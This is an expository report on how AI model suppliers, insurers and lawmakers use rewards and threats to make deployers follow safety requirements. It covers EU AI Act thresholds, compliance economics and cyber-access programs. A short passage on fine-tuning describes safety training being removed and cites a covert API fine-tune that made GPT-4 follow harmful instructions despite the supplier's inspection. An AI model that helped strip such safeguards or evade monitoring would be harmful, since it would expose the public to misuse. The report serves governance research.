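# Inducement and coercion in getting AI deployers to follow safety requirements

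## Who deploys AI models and what their suppliers ask of them

A company that develops an AI model usually lets other organisations use it. Some build it into products such as medical chatbots and hiring tools, some retrain it on their own data, and some run platforms that pass it on to their customers. The developer is then a supplier and the other organisations are deployers. Suppliers set safety requirements for deployers, such as avoiding banned uses, filtering content, checking who the users are and reporting incidents. Deployers have to carry out these requirements, often at some cost and often where the supplier can't see.

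Suppliers, insurers and governments can each reward AI deployers that comply with safety requirements or threaten those that do not. Researchers have long compared rewards with threats in other industries and in laboratories, but they have almost never studied AI deployers, so conclusions about deployers have to draw on evidence from those other settings. How much of that evidence applies depends on who the deployers are, how much of their conduct a supplier can observe, and what the supplier could take away from them.

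### One model, four kinds of deployer

Suppose a supplier offers the same model in four ways at once: through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the supplier's servers), through a fine-tuning service, as downloadable weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), and through other companies' platforms. Few suppliers do all of this with one model, but the example makes the four ways easy to compare.

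The API customer might be a firm that sells a tutoring app. It writes the instructions that precede each pupil's message, connects the model to tools and databases, decides who may sign up, and can add its own filters. It cannot access the model's weights. The supplier can see much of how the model is used, because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes classifiers that screen traffic to GPT-5 and later models for hazardous content. The supplier cannot see how the rest of the product works, such as whether a doctor reads an answer before the patient does. The supplier can withhold nearly everything it provides, and can do so in steps. OpenAI may begin by delaying answers to a suspect user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a customer or to slow, suspend or end its access.

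A customer who fine-tunes a model on the supplier's servers uploads training examples, the supplier runs the extra training, and the customer then sends requests to the changed model without ever holding a copy. The customer can alter the model's behaviour, including its refusals. The supplier can inspect the training data and later requests, reject a dataset, or switch the changed model off. This inspection can fail. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the fullest treatment of this group of deployers, cites an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API until it acted on harmful instructions.

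Downloading a model's weights shifts control from the supplier to the fine-tuner, who can retrain the model, remove its refusals and all its filters, and run it on a machine with no connection to the supplier. The supplier sees only what the fine-tuner chooses to publish and cannot recall the copy. It can still withhold things it has not yet provided, such as technical support or the next model, and it can rely on its licence, though that has limits.

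Some platform operators, such as Hugging Face, store weights for others to download. Others, such as cloud services and resellers, run a model or relay requests to it for paying customers. Both kinds can decide what to list, whom to admit and what to screen. A supplier can monitor requests that reach its own servers, though it may not know who sent them. Otherwise it depends on the information the operator passes on. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, require prior review and approval of any business that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An ordinary app that uses an OpenAI model does not need that approval. Anthropic applies its rules to people who reach its Claude models through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and forbids unauthorised resale. The threat of cutting off an operator is large and rather indiscriminate, because it would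 also cut off all of the operator's customers, including those that did nothing wrong.

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also runs the GPT Store, where others distribute products built on them. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones, and that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Both counts are old, but at this scale no supplier can know most of its deployers individually.

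### What the requirements are

The examples below come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American suppliers. Deployers can use their leading models through APIs but cannot download them. The current version of Anthropic's policy dates from 12 November 2026, according to the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas.

- Banned uses. OpenAI rules out real-money gambling and facial recognition databases built without people's consent.
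- Human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person, with authority to change the output, to review a diagnosis or a credit decision before anyone relies on it.
- Disclosure. Anthropic also requires that the person who receives such advice, or is the subject of such a decision, learns that AI produced it.
- Independent technical limits. Where Claude controls dangerous equipment, Anthropic wants a controller that does not depend on the model to cap things like speed, force or dose.
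- User checks. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to tie every upload to a user and to send OpenAI a scrambled identifier for that user.
- Safeguards for minors. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers to add protections when they serve children, on top of the general policies.
- Content filters. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-written policies that developers can feed to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content.
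- Limits on training other models. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs, or scores and labels from its models, to train substitutes for its own models.
- Incident reporting. Anthropic asks users to notify it of outputs they believe to be inaccurate, biased or harmful.

These differ in force and purpose. The banned uses and the human review are conditions of access. The user identifiers and the reports of harmful output are closer to requests, and the filter policies are free help that a developer may ignore. OpenAI justifies the rule on training by arguing that a copied capability can lack the original's safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and deployers may well notice this.

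The requirements differ most in how easily a supplier can check them. A supplier can see a request for malware in the traffic to its model, but it cannot see whether a person reviewed the model's output, because that review happens inside the deployer's business. The chance that a supplier detects non-compliance (the detection probability) therefore varies within a single policy, from fairly high for a crude banned use to close to zero for a loan decision made without human review.

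### How fine-tuning undoes safety training, and where EU law draws the line

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its development, by training it further on examples of good answers and good refusals. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights again, towards whatever the new examples reward. If none of them rewards refusing, the model can gradually lose the habit while keeping its other abilities. Researchers have deliberately undone safety training at fairly low cost while largely preserving a model's capabilities. It can also happen by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets made both open and API-accessible models less safe. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. They show that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but not how easily it would do so in a 2026 model, since suppliers have kept trying to make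 their safeguards harder to remove.

Accidental violations matter a great deal for any scheme of rewards or threats. A firm may fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Such a firm needs a test that reveals the problem more than it needs an incentive to comply.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is normally the supplier. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies the model also becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models). As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation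 used to train the original model.

Modifiers often cannot know that figure. If they cannot estimate it either, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For the modification only, a modifier that exceeds the threshold must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

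Hardly anyone crosses that threshold at present, as the Commission acknowledges. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modification is one third of that, or 10²⁵. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If computing is proportional to cost, an ordinary fine-tune of this model would use less than 3 × 10²³ operations, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can use even less. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that such a change significantly raises systemic risk, however little computing it used. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test as decisive and assures developers that most fine-tuning will not give them a provider's duties. It also notes that the guidelines do not bind the EU's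 Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final.

When a model is fine-tuned through an API, the European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier. Control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests the modifier is the supplier. When a developer uploads a model to a repository that only hosts it, the developer becomes the provider, not the repository.

A deployer can also acquire duties without changing a model's weights. Under the Act, a firm that builds a third-party model into hiring software is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the whole system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) worked through those duties with a bank's software and compliance teams, and found that such a firm struggles to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. An EU amendment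 has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. For now, then, a European deployer that neither trains nor heavily modifies models is affected by this part of the law mostly through what its supplier asks of it.

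### Should governments regulate these deployers directly?

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote only about deployers that modify a model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it, not those that use it unchanged. They worry that a modifier can undo whatever the law requires the supplier to do. For example, a supplier might meet its obligation by training its model to refuse to give advice on chemical weapons, but the public is no safer if a fine-tuner then removes the refusal.

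Direct rules would let a regulator act against that fine-tuner without waiting for the supplier. They would also make clear to well-meaning firms what to check for. Light duties such as registration would show the authorities who is modifying what, which nobody now knows precisely.

The number and variety of deployers make them hard to regulate. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, so rules could drive start-ups out and leave the market to the large suppliers. Other firms might ignore the rules because they lack the money to comply or think enforcement unlikely, and a regulator would need far more staff to enforce them. A firm that fine-tunes a model may also not know it has disabled a safeguard, and may be unable to repair it with only API access.

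Regulating suppliers instead would build on measures that many already claim to take, such as monitoring use and limiting fine-tuning. But most such measures are impractical once the weights are public, and a supplier that fears liability may ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for too long. A company barred from training on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning and evade the ban.

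Williams and colleagues favor acting in stages, with voluntary guidance now, supplier duties that cover foreseeable modifications, and direct rules later if harm occurs. The direct rules they sketch would apply to anyone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes significant changes to its safeguards or has other reason to think the modification has created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register, then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

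The paper's argument is careful but has little data behind it, which the paper more or less acknowledges by calling verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". It is strongest in explaining why a regulator would struggle. A supplier that tries to police its customers by contract faces the same difficulties, but it already runs the servers that many of those customers depend on.

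### How much non-compliance there is

Nobody has measured how often deployers in general break safety requirements. The closest evidence is a small study of open-source software. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined 45 GitHub projects and found that 25 of them (about 56 per cent) appeared to violate the terms of use of a model they used.

That percentage depends on how they chose the 45 projects. They took 16 keywords from the AI Act's descriptions of high-risk uses, such as healthcare, finance and drones, and collected 12,523 Python projects listed under related topics on GitHub. They kept the 173 that depend on a widely used software library from Hugging Face, then read the code by hand and kept the 45 in which a model's output drives a decision. In 36 of these, the output led to an action without human intervention. One project sends a vehicle's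 sensor data to a model and applies the throttle and brake commands the model returns.

The most common potential violation, found in 14 projects, was using OpenAI's GPT models to automate high-stakes decisions without human review. Llama accounted for six projects and Gemini for five, mostly over medical, legal or financial advice. The study's text attributes all the potential violations to proprietary models, but its breakdown includes Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. These four make up 13 of the 32 pairings of a project with a model family, so the apparent breaches are not confined to API customers.

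The 56 per cent figure is a poor guide to deployers in general. The researchers chose risky fields and, within them, projects that automate decisions, where rules on human review are most likely to apply. The 25 projects are 14 per cent of all 173, and that is a minimum, since the researchers assessed compliance only in the 45. Open-source code is also weak evidence about commercial products. Many such projects may be student work or demonstrations that are never used with real patients or bank accounts, and a company that sells to hospitals may add a human reviewer who doesn't appear in the code. The library requirement excluded software that only calls an API. Reading code could also undercount violations, because it would not catch an operator who deliberately hides a banned use.

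The study also does not show why these programmers did not follow the terms. Some may have weighed the terms and ignored them, but it seems more likely that many never read them or did not think of a hobby project as a "high-stakes decision". People who knowingly ignore terms need quite different treatment from people who do not realize the terms apply to them, since a threat can deter only those who know about it.

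### Offers, threats, warnings and persuasion

Suppose a supplier wants a deployer to start checking its users' identities. The supplier offers an inducement if it promises a benefit for complying and leaves the deployer no worse off than before if it declines. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved customers adjusted safeguards for security work, is similar to an inducement. The supplier makes a threat if it says it will make the deployer worse off than before, for example by suspending its account, unless the deployer complies.

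A warning tells someone about a loss that a third party may impose and that the speaker does not control. A supplier gives a warning when it reminds a hiring-software firm of the duties that take effect in December 2027, because the supplier will not enforce them. Persuasion attaches no reward or penalty. For example, a supplier might show a firm that identity checks have cut fraud at similar firms.

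In practice, a single message can combine advice with a threat. OpenAI tells developers that user identifiers reduce the chance of one person's misuse disrupting access for the whole organisation. This reads as friendly advice, but it also carries a mild threat, because OpenAI is the one that would disrupt access.

The phrase "than before" raises a harder difficulty. Suppose a customer's list price is $10,000 a month, but the customer has paid $8,000 for two years under a standing discount. The supplier then announces that it will continue the discount only for customers that check their users' identities. Measured against the list price, this is an inducement, because the customer saves $2,000 a month by complying and pays the ordinary rate otherwise. Measured against last month's bill, it is a threat, because declining raises the bill by $2,000. For a new customer, the same prices, $8,000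 with checks and $10,000 without, would be an offer on any reading.

Telling a threat from an offer therefore requires a baseline, the position against which gains and losses are counted, as well as the price list. The definitions above use what the deployer actually had as the baseline, which makes the withdrawn discount a threat. Other baselines are also defensible. If the contract had always stated that the discount would end in December, the deployer should have expected to pay $10,000 from January, and a conditional renewal looks like an offer. A lawyer might instead ask what the deployer was entitled to, regardless of what it had grown used to.

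Suppliers' ordinary terms raise the same issue. "Use our model as long as you follow our policy" is an offer to a firm that has built nothing yet. Two years later, when the firm has a product and a payroll that depend on the model, the same sentence works as a threat. OpenAI's approval rule for access platforms will affect operators in both ways from 20 November 2026. A newcomer that wins approval will gain a new business, while operators already relaying requests freely, if there are any, will need permission to continue.

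## How a deployer weighs a reward against a threat

Suppose a supplier asks a deployer to check its users' identities. The deployer can pay for the checks, or skip them and hope the supplier doesn't find out. In the simplest economic model, a reward and a threat of the same size have the same effect. The two differ once the model includes what the deployer stands to lose and what each method costs the supplier. Almost all of this work is theory, much of it about legal systems and states, and researchers have hardly tested it on AI deployers. The theory describes what a firm would do if it calculated its interests, which real deployers may do badly or not at all.

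### The compliance condition

Complying costs the deployer c per year, and the supplier catches a deployer that breaks the requirement with probability p. The supplier gives the deployer a reward R, such as a discount. If it catches the deployer breaking the requirement, it takes back the reward and imposes a penalty F.

A deployer that complies ends up with R − c. One that does not comply keeps R with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it loses R and suffers F. On average it ends up with (1 − p)R − pF. Complying is at least as good when

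c ≤ p(R + F).

The reward and the penalty appear only as a sum, so a dollar of one can replace a dollar of the other. If p is 0.5, a deployer whose checks cost $3,000 will comply for a $6,000 reward, under a $6,000 penalty, or with $3,000 of each. In *Carrots vs. Sticks*, a survey of the theory in law and economics, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) derive the same equivalence by treating rewards and penalties separately. They start by assuming that people care only about money and are indifferent to risk.

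The probability of detection often matters more than the choice between a reward and a penalty, because it multiplies both. Neither works when detection is very unlikely. If a supplier would catch a missing human review 1 per cent of the time, a $100,000 reward justifies at most $1,000 of effort, and so does a $100,000 penalty.

Mistakes in checking weaken both the reward and the penalty further. Suppose a check wrongly flags a share x of the compliant deployers it examines and wrongly clears a share y of the violators. The condition for compliance becomes c ≤ p(1 − x − y)(R + F). If x is 10 per cent and y is 20 per cent, the reward and the penalty each lose 30 per cent of their effect. But the harm to a wrongly flagged deployer depends on the scheme. A security firm whose legitimate work looks like hacking might lose a discount under a reward scheme and its access to the model under a penalty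 scheme.

### Dependence limits the threat

Ending a deployer's access is usually the worst thing a supplier can do to it. When that is the case, the threatened penalty, F, can't exceed S, the deployer's dependence, which is what it would lose by moving to its next-best supplier. A supplier that can also sue for damages or embarrass a customer in public can threaten somewhat more. For a firm that has downloaded a model's weights, S covers only support and future models.

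All figures in this example are invented. The cost of complying is spread evenly across deployers from $0 to $10,000 a year, and p is 0.5. Some deployers would lose $3,000 by switching suppliers, and others would lose $20,000.

| Scheme | Share complying if S = $3,000 | Share complying if S = $20,000 | Average reward paid per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of cut-off | 15% | 100% | $0 |
| $8,000 reward | 40% | 40% | $5,600 |
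| Both | 55% | 100% | $6,200 if S = $3,000; $8,000 if S = $20,000 |

The threat of cut-off is worth 0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500 to a deployer in the first group, so only the 15 per cent with costs below $1,500 comply. It is worth $10,000 to a deployer in the second group, so everyone complies. The reward is worth 0.5 × $8,000 = $4,000 to a deployer in either group. In the first group, the threat and reward together are worth 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500, so 55 per cent comply. In the second group, adding the reward means paying $8,000 to every deployer without increasing compliance, since the threat alone is enough.

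With these figures, the threat secures more compliance than the reward when S is above $8,000, and less when S is below that. To choose between them, a supplier therefore needs to know roughly how dependent its customers are, and it usually has to guess. Surveys, rather than this calculation, are needed to establish whether dependent firms really do give way more readily.

The 15 per cent compliance rate also makes the threat look slightly more effective than it is. Of every 1,000 weakly dependent deployers, 850 do not comply. The supplier catches 425 of them and cuts them off, and the other 425 carry on unnoticed. Each deployer that is cut off loses $3,000 and takes its business elsewhere, perhaps to a supplier with looser rules or to a model it can download. The supplier loses the fees from these deployers and may not make anyone safer by cutting them off.

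S also changes over time. A deployer becomes more dependent on a model as it builds more software around that model. A reward can add to this dependence, since a customer with an $8,000 discount has more to lose by leaving. The political scientist David Baldwin observed in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that a reward can set up a later threat, because people come to expect what they have been getting.

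### Why promises cost more when they succeed

A supplier has to pay when a deployer accepts its offer, but it doesn't have to do anything when the deployer gives in to a threat. Baldwin, who credits the point to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), concluded that promises tend to require more of the sender when they succeed and threats tend to require more when they fail.

This affects how large threats and promises can get. Both are more likely to work when they are bigger. The sender is then less likely to have to carry out a threat, but more likely to have to pay out on a promise, and each payment is larger. In the example, raising the reward from $8,000 to $10,000 lifts compliance from 40 to 50 per cent and raises the average payment from $5,600 to $7,500. Winning over every deployer takes a reward of $20,000, which the supplier would then pay to all of them. A $20,000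 threat against the heavily dependent group also wins over every deployer in it, and the supplier never bears the cost of carrying it out.

Baldwin expected a sender that is unsure of its chances to make smaller promises and bigger threats. Terms of service that reserve the right to end access over any breach fit that pattern, though a cautious lawyer would probably write them anyway. He also expected threats to be cheaper than promises where most people would obey in any case, since punishing the few who disobey costs less than paying the many who don't. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give a threshold for this, which they credit to a 1984 paper by Wittman. If a reward and a penalty cost the same to apply and nobody makes mistakes, penalties are cheaper than rewards when more than half the people comply and more expensive when fewer than half do.

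The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, applied similar reasoning to groups that need their members' help. Rewards suit tasks that need only a few people, while punishments suit those that need nearly everybody, although punishments can breed hostility. In Oliver's example, an arts fund that needs gifts from 5 per cent of a town should print the donors' names in a programme rather than punish everyone else. A strike needs nearly every worker, so strikers threaten those who break it. Safety requirements include both kinds of task. A ban on writing malware is of little use unless practically every deployer observes it, but a supplier that wants to try out a new content filter, or learn about incidents it can't see, could manage with a few dozen volunteers.

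All these comparisons count only what the supplier spends. When the threat gets every deployer in the second group to comply, those deployers spend an average of $5,000 each without reimbursement. The threat is cheap for the supplier partly because the deployers bear that cost. The model leaves out the possibility that new customers may expect this and sign up with another supplier, and that existing ones may resent it.

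Baldwin was writing about states during the Vietnam War and presented his claims as tentative hypotheses, partly deduced and partly borrowed from other disciplines. The cost asymmetry is the firmest of them because it follows from what a conditional promise is, without any assumption about how states or firms feel. It does assume that a threat stays equally believable however large it gets, which Baldwin called questionable.

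### Where the reward money goes

The $8,000 reward costs an average of $5,600 per deployer. Only $800 of that covers the expense of complying, since 40 per cent of deployers comply, at an average cost of $2,000. Another $2,400 goes to violators whom the supplier fails to catch. The remaining $2,400 is what compliers receive beyond their costs, because a deployer whose checks cost $500 collects the same $8,000 as one whose checks cost $3,900.

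Some deployers would have complied without any reward. A bank may check its customers' identities because banking law requires it, so a supplier that offers a general discount for identity checks pays the bank for something it already does. If 30 of 100 deployers would have complied anyway, a supplier offering $8,000 each spends $240,000 on them without changing what they do. In principle, the supplier could offer each deployer just enough to cover its costs, but it would need to know those costs, and every deployer has a reason to exaggerate them.

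The supplier can spend less by paying only deployers it has checked and found complying. Violators then get nothing, and a deployer that complies has a 50 per cent chance of receiving $8,000. That chance is worth $4,000 on average, so 40 per cent still comply, but the average cost per deployer drops from $5,600 to $1,600. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call a reward that everyone keeps unless caught violating an "annullable carrot", and regard the money that goes to unchecked deployers as wasted.

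Paying deployers only after a check is cheaper for a supplier, but there are still reasons to grant a discount upfront and threaten to withdraw it. A supplier that pays only after a check saves money by quietly checking less, and deployers that suspect this will value the offer less. A supplier that has already granted the discount has a reason to check, because that is how it gets money back. Paying only after a check also puts off cautious deployers, since they are certain to bear the expense of complying but may receive nothing. Complying is the safe choice for a deployer that already has the discount.

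The choice of incentive also depends on what the supplier can prove. A supplier can use traffic records to prove that a customer asked for malware, but it can't easily prove that the customer never did so through another account. A cancellable discount suits a ban on such requests because the supplier only has to prove a violation. If the requirement is human review of medical advice, the deployer can hand over its own records to show that it complied.

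A deployer has good reason to hand over evidence about its compliance if there is a reward for doing so, and good reason to hide it if the only consequence is a penalty. The reward and the penalty therefore no longer share the same p, and the compliance condition is no longer symmetric. Suppose the supplier pays $8,000 to any deployer that passes a reliable audit, and the deployer pays $1,000 for the audit. Every deployer whose compliance costs less than $7,000 now gains by complying. The supplier again spends an average of $5,600 per deployer, but 70 per cent of deployers comply instead of 40 per cent.

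Some psychologists took this idea further and argued that a sender who uses promises need not monitor at all. Baldwin thought that went too far, because people can falsify evidence, and people who comply may be too disorganised to prove it. For AI deployers, falsified evidence seems the more serious problem, because a firm can write a good procedure for human review and still have an employee approve every output without reading it.

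If no such evidence exists, spending on detection may raise compliance more than spending on larger rewards. With the original cancellable discount, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift compliance from 40 to 72 per cent, and the average reward payment would rise only to about $6,000, plus the cost of the extra checks. If p fell to 0.05, 4 per cent would comply and the supplier would pay about $7,600 per deployer, nearly all of it to violators.

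### Whether deployers believe the supplier

The compliance condition assumes that the supplier will do what it has announced. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees, and the customer knows this. If heavily dependent deployers see only a 30 per cent chance that the supplier would end their access after catching them, the $20,000 threat deters them no more than a certain loss of $6,000 would. Compliance then falls from 100 to 30 per cent, which is below what the $8,000 reward achieves. The problem is worst with the largest customers, because the supplier also depends on them, even if they depend heavily on it.

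A supplier doesn't need to be able to cut off everybody, though. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest illustrate this with a dictator who has a single bullet. He threatens one citizen, who obeys, so he still has the bullet to threaten the next. A reward can't be reused this way, because it has to be given to the first person who complies. The threat works repeatedly only if people know the order in which the dictator will threaten them and can't act together. Deployers don't know who will be checked next, so the argument fits them only loosely, but the second condition is still relevant. A supplier that could do without any one of its customers might have to back down if twenty of them jointly refused a requirement.

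Promises can also lack credibility, since a supplier saves money by not paying once the deployer has done the work. It could also invent a violation to withdraw a discount. Courts, reputation, and an outside auditor who decides whether the deployer complied all limit this. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe another remedy, in which the party making the promise sets aside a fixed sum that will either reward compliance or pay for enforcement. Because it spends the money either way, it gains nothing by lying about what the other party did.

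A deployer has similar grounds to distrust a threat if the supplier sells a competing product, because the supplier may profit from cutting off a rival whether or not the rival broke a rule. It is easy to believe that such a supplier would cut off access, but a deployer that expects this even if it behaves well has little reason to comply.

### Rewards can invite demands for more

A firm known to buy off its opponents gives other people a reason to become opponents. Baldwin called this blackmail and mentioned the suggestion, perhaps a joke, that poor countries should keep a domestic communist threat alive to qualify for American aid. Habitually using threats carries less of this risk because nobody expects to be paid.

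A reward can lead a deployer to delay complying or to overstate its costs. A firm that planned to introduce identity checks in March might wait until June if it hears that the supplier is considering a discount for firms that add them. One that already has the discount might say that its costs have risen and ask for more. Both are easy to try, since the supplier can't see the firm's true costs. The risk is greatest when a supplier negotiates case by case and pays most to whoever resists longest. Publishing a reward on the same terms for everyone, including firms that already comply, removes the advantage of holding out. But the supplier then spends more rewarding firms for what they were already doing, so it can't fully avoid both problems.

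Nobody appears to have measured how often deployers behave like this. Baldwin offered the point as a hypothesis about governments. A firm that stalls over a modest discount also risks annoying a supplier it needs.

### When supplier and deployer share the work of safety

In the cases so far, the supplier sets the requirement and the deployer bears its cost. Often, though, both can make a product safer, and each would rather the other paid. Two recent papers model this situation with a government setting the rules, and their results differ on what happens when the rules apply to the deployer.

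Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Safety in this model means fewer ordinary accidents, for example a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both sides can buy more of it by collecting data for safety training. The supplier invests first. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. If a firm invests at all, it brings its total safety training up to the level

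N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b measures how much accidents cost a firm that has too little safety data, λ is the price of each additional data point, β describes how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. A fine for accidents raises b, while a subsidy for safety work lowers λ. Since b and λ appear in the formula only as a ratio, a fine that doubles b has the same effect as a subsidy that halves λ. If β is 1, either one raises N by about 41 per cent. A reward and a penalty are therefore interchangeable at the margin, as they are in the compliance condition, even though this model is much richer.

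Fines reduce the profits of firms that deploy AI and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise profits but require public money. If the AI supplier has already invested so much in safety that the firms add nothing, only a subsidy to the supplier will increase safety. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they negotiate separately, so they never do.

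The model assumes perfect enforcement, which removes the main difficulty in the compliance condition. This assumption is more reasonable for a fine on accidents, which customers may notice and report, than for a rule about what happens inside a firm. The model also assumes that all firms are alike, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Its finding that fines and subsidies have equal force is therefore about visible, everyday failures.

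*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a supplier of an AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it. The supplier invests in performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and they split the revenue in agreed shares. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the supplier, for the finished product or for both, with penalties strict enough that any firm that stays in the market complies.

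In the model's simplest example, the two sides split revenue equally and face the same costs. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.45, which the product already exceeds. Because the supplier knows the specialist must reach 0.45 regardless, it does better to contribute nothing and save its own costs. The specialist then provides exactly 0.45 alone, so the rule reduces total safety from 0.5 to 0.45. By the model's formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety until the specialist gives up on the product.

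Minimums on both parties can work much better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the supplier and 1.0 from the finished product, total safety doubles, and both companies earn more than without regulation. Each wanted to invest more but couldn't rely on the other to do the same, and the rules let it do so. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs for a wide range of costs, provided both sides would invest in safety and performance without regulation.

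Tsoy finds no such backfiring. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. But Laufer and colleagues did let the two sides negotiate their shares, and weak rules still backfired. Much of the disagreement probably comes from when the parties negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the shares before anyone invests, so a supplier that invests less still collects its percentage. In Tsoy's, they settle the fee after the supplier has invested, and a less safe model earns a lower fee. API prices are mostly public and the same for everyone, so they don't closely resemble either arrangement. Until someone has data on how suppliers respond to rules for deployers, backfiring is only a possibility worth checking for.

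The same thing could happen without a regulator. A supplier has less reason to filter harmful output if its terms make customers responsible for doing so. If those customers comply only when the supplier is likely to catch them, the product may end up with less protection than before.

### Rewards and punishments between rival developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments, but among developers racing for the same breakthrough, with no suppliers or customers in the model. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well.

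When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above about 78 per cent, safe developers do better and safety spreads without help. Below about 33 per cent, the group as a whole gains more from racing ahead. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe developers do better than safe ones, so the others copy them.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers sacrifice some of their own speed to punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did, and it helped even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards did better only when the giver sacrificed a lot of speed and the recipient gained considerably more than the giver lost. Developers that gave rewards stayed rare, because safe developers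 that accepted rewards without giving any did better.

When the risk was low, effective punishment suppressed fast development that would have benefited the group. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and punishments once there is good reason to think the risk is high.

Few of the details apply to deployers, because a supplier is not usually racing its customers, and it can offer money or withdraw access, whereas these developers can only change each other's speed. The advice about uncertain risks does apply, as the worked example shows. Suppose that identity checks prevent only $2,000 of harm per deployer. The threat makes all the heavily dependent deployers comply, at an average cost of $5,000, for a net loss of $3,000 each. Only deployers that can comply for less than $4,000 accept the $8,000 reward, and their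 average cost is $2,000, so the checks roughly break even. If the checks prevent $50,000 of harm instead, the threat produces a net benefit of $45,000 per deployer and the reward only $19,200, because 60 per cent of deployers turn it down.

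## Inducements that suppliers, insurers and lawmakers offer

Suppliers today mostly offer AI deployers a model that refuses less, a promise to pay legal bills, or a free content filter. Insurers offer cover, and lawmakers offer some protection in court. Few of these rewards look like the $8,000 discount in the worked example. The terms are public, so it is fairly easy to see what a deployer has to do and what it gets. Hardly anybody has published data on whether the offers change what deployers do, so that is much harder to tell.

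### More capable models for verified security firms

Suppliers have taken inducements furthest in cybersecurity. A defender testing a company's network and a criminal attacking it may send a model the same request, and the supplier's safeguards block both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. A supplier that knows who is asking can refuse fewer requests and require security controls and closer monitoring in return.

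Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Controls the applicant must attest | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | No default limit | Two days |
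| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw) | The same key rule, plus phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | Up to 25 | None |

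Applicants also prove their identity, describe their work and, unless exempt, let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. For the Red Team tier, a firm hired to break into its clients' systems needs outside evidence of competence, such as a recognised accreditation. Anthropic reviews applicants for the top tier together with the US government.

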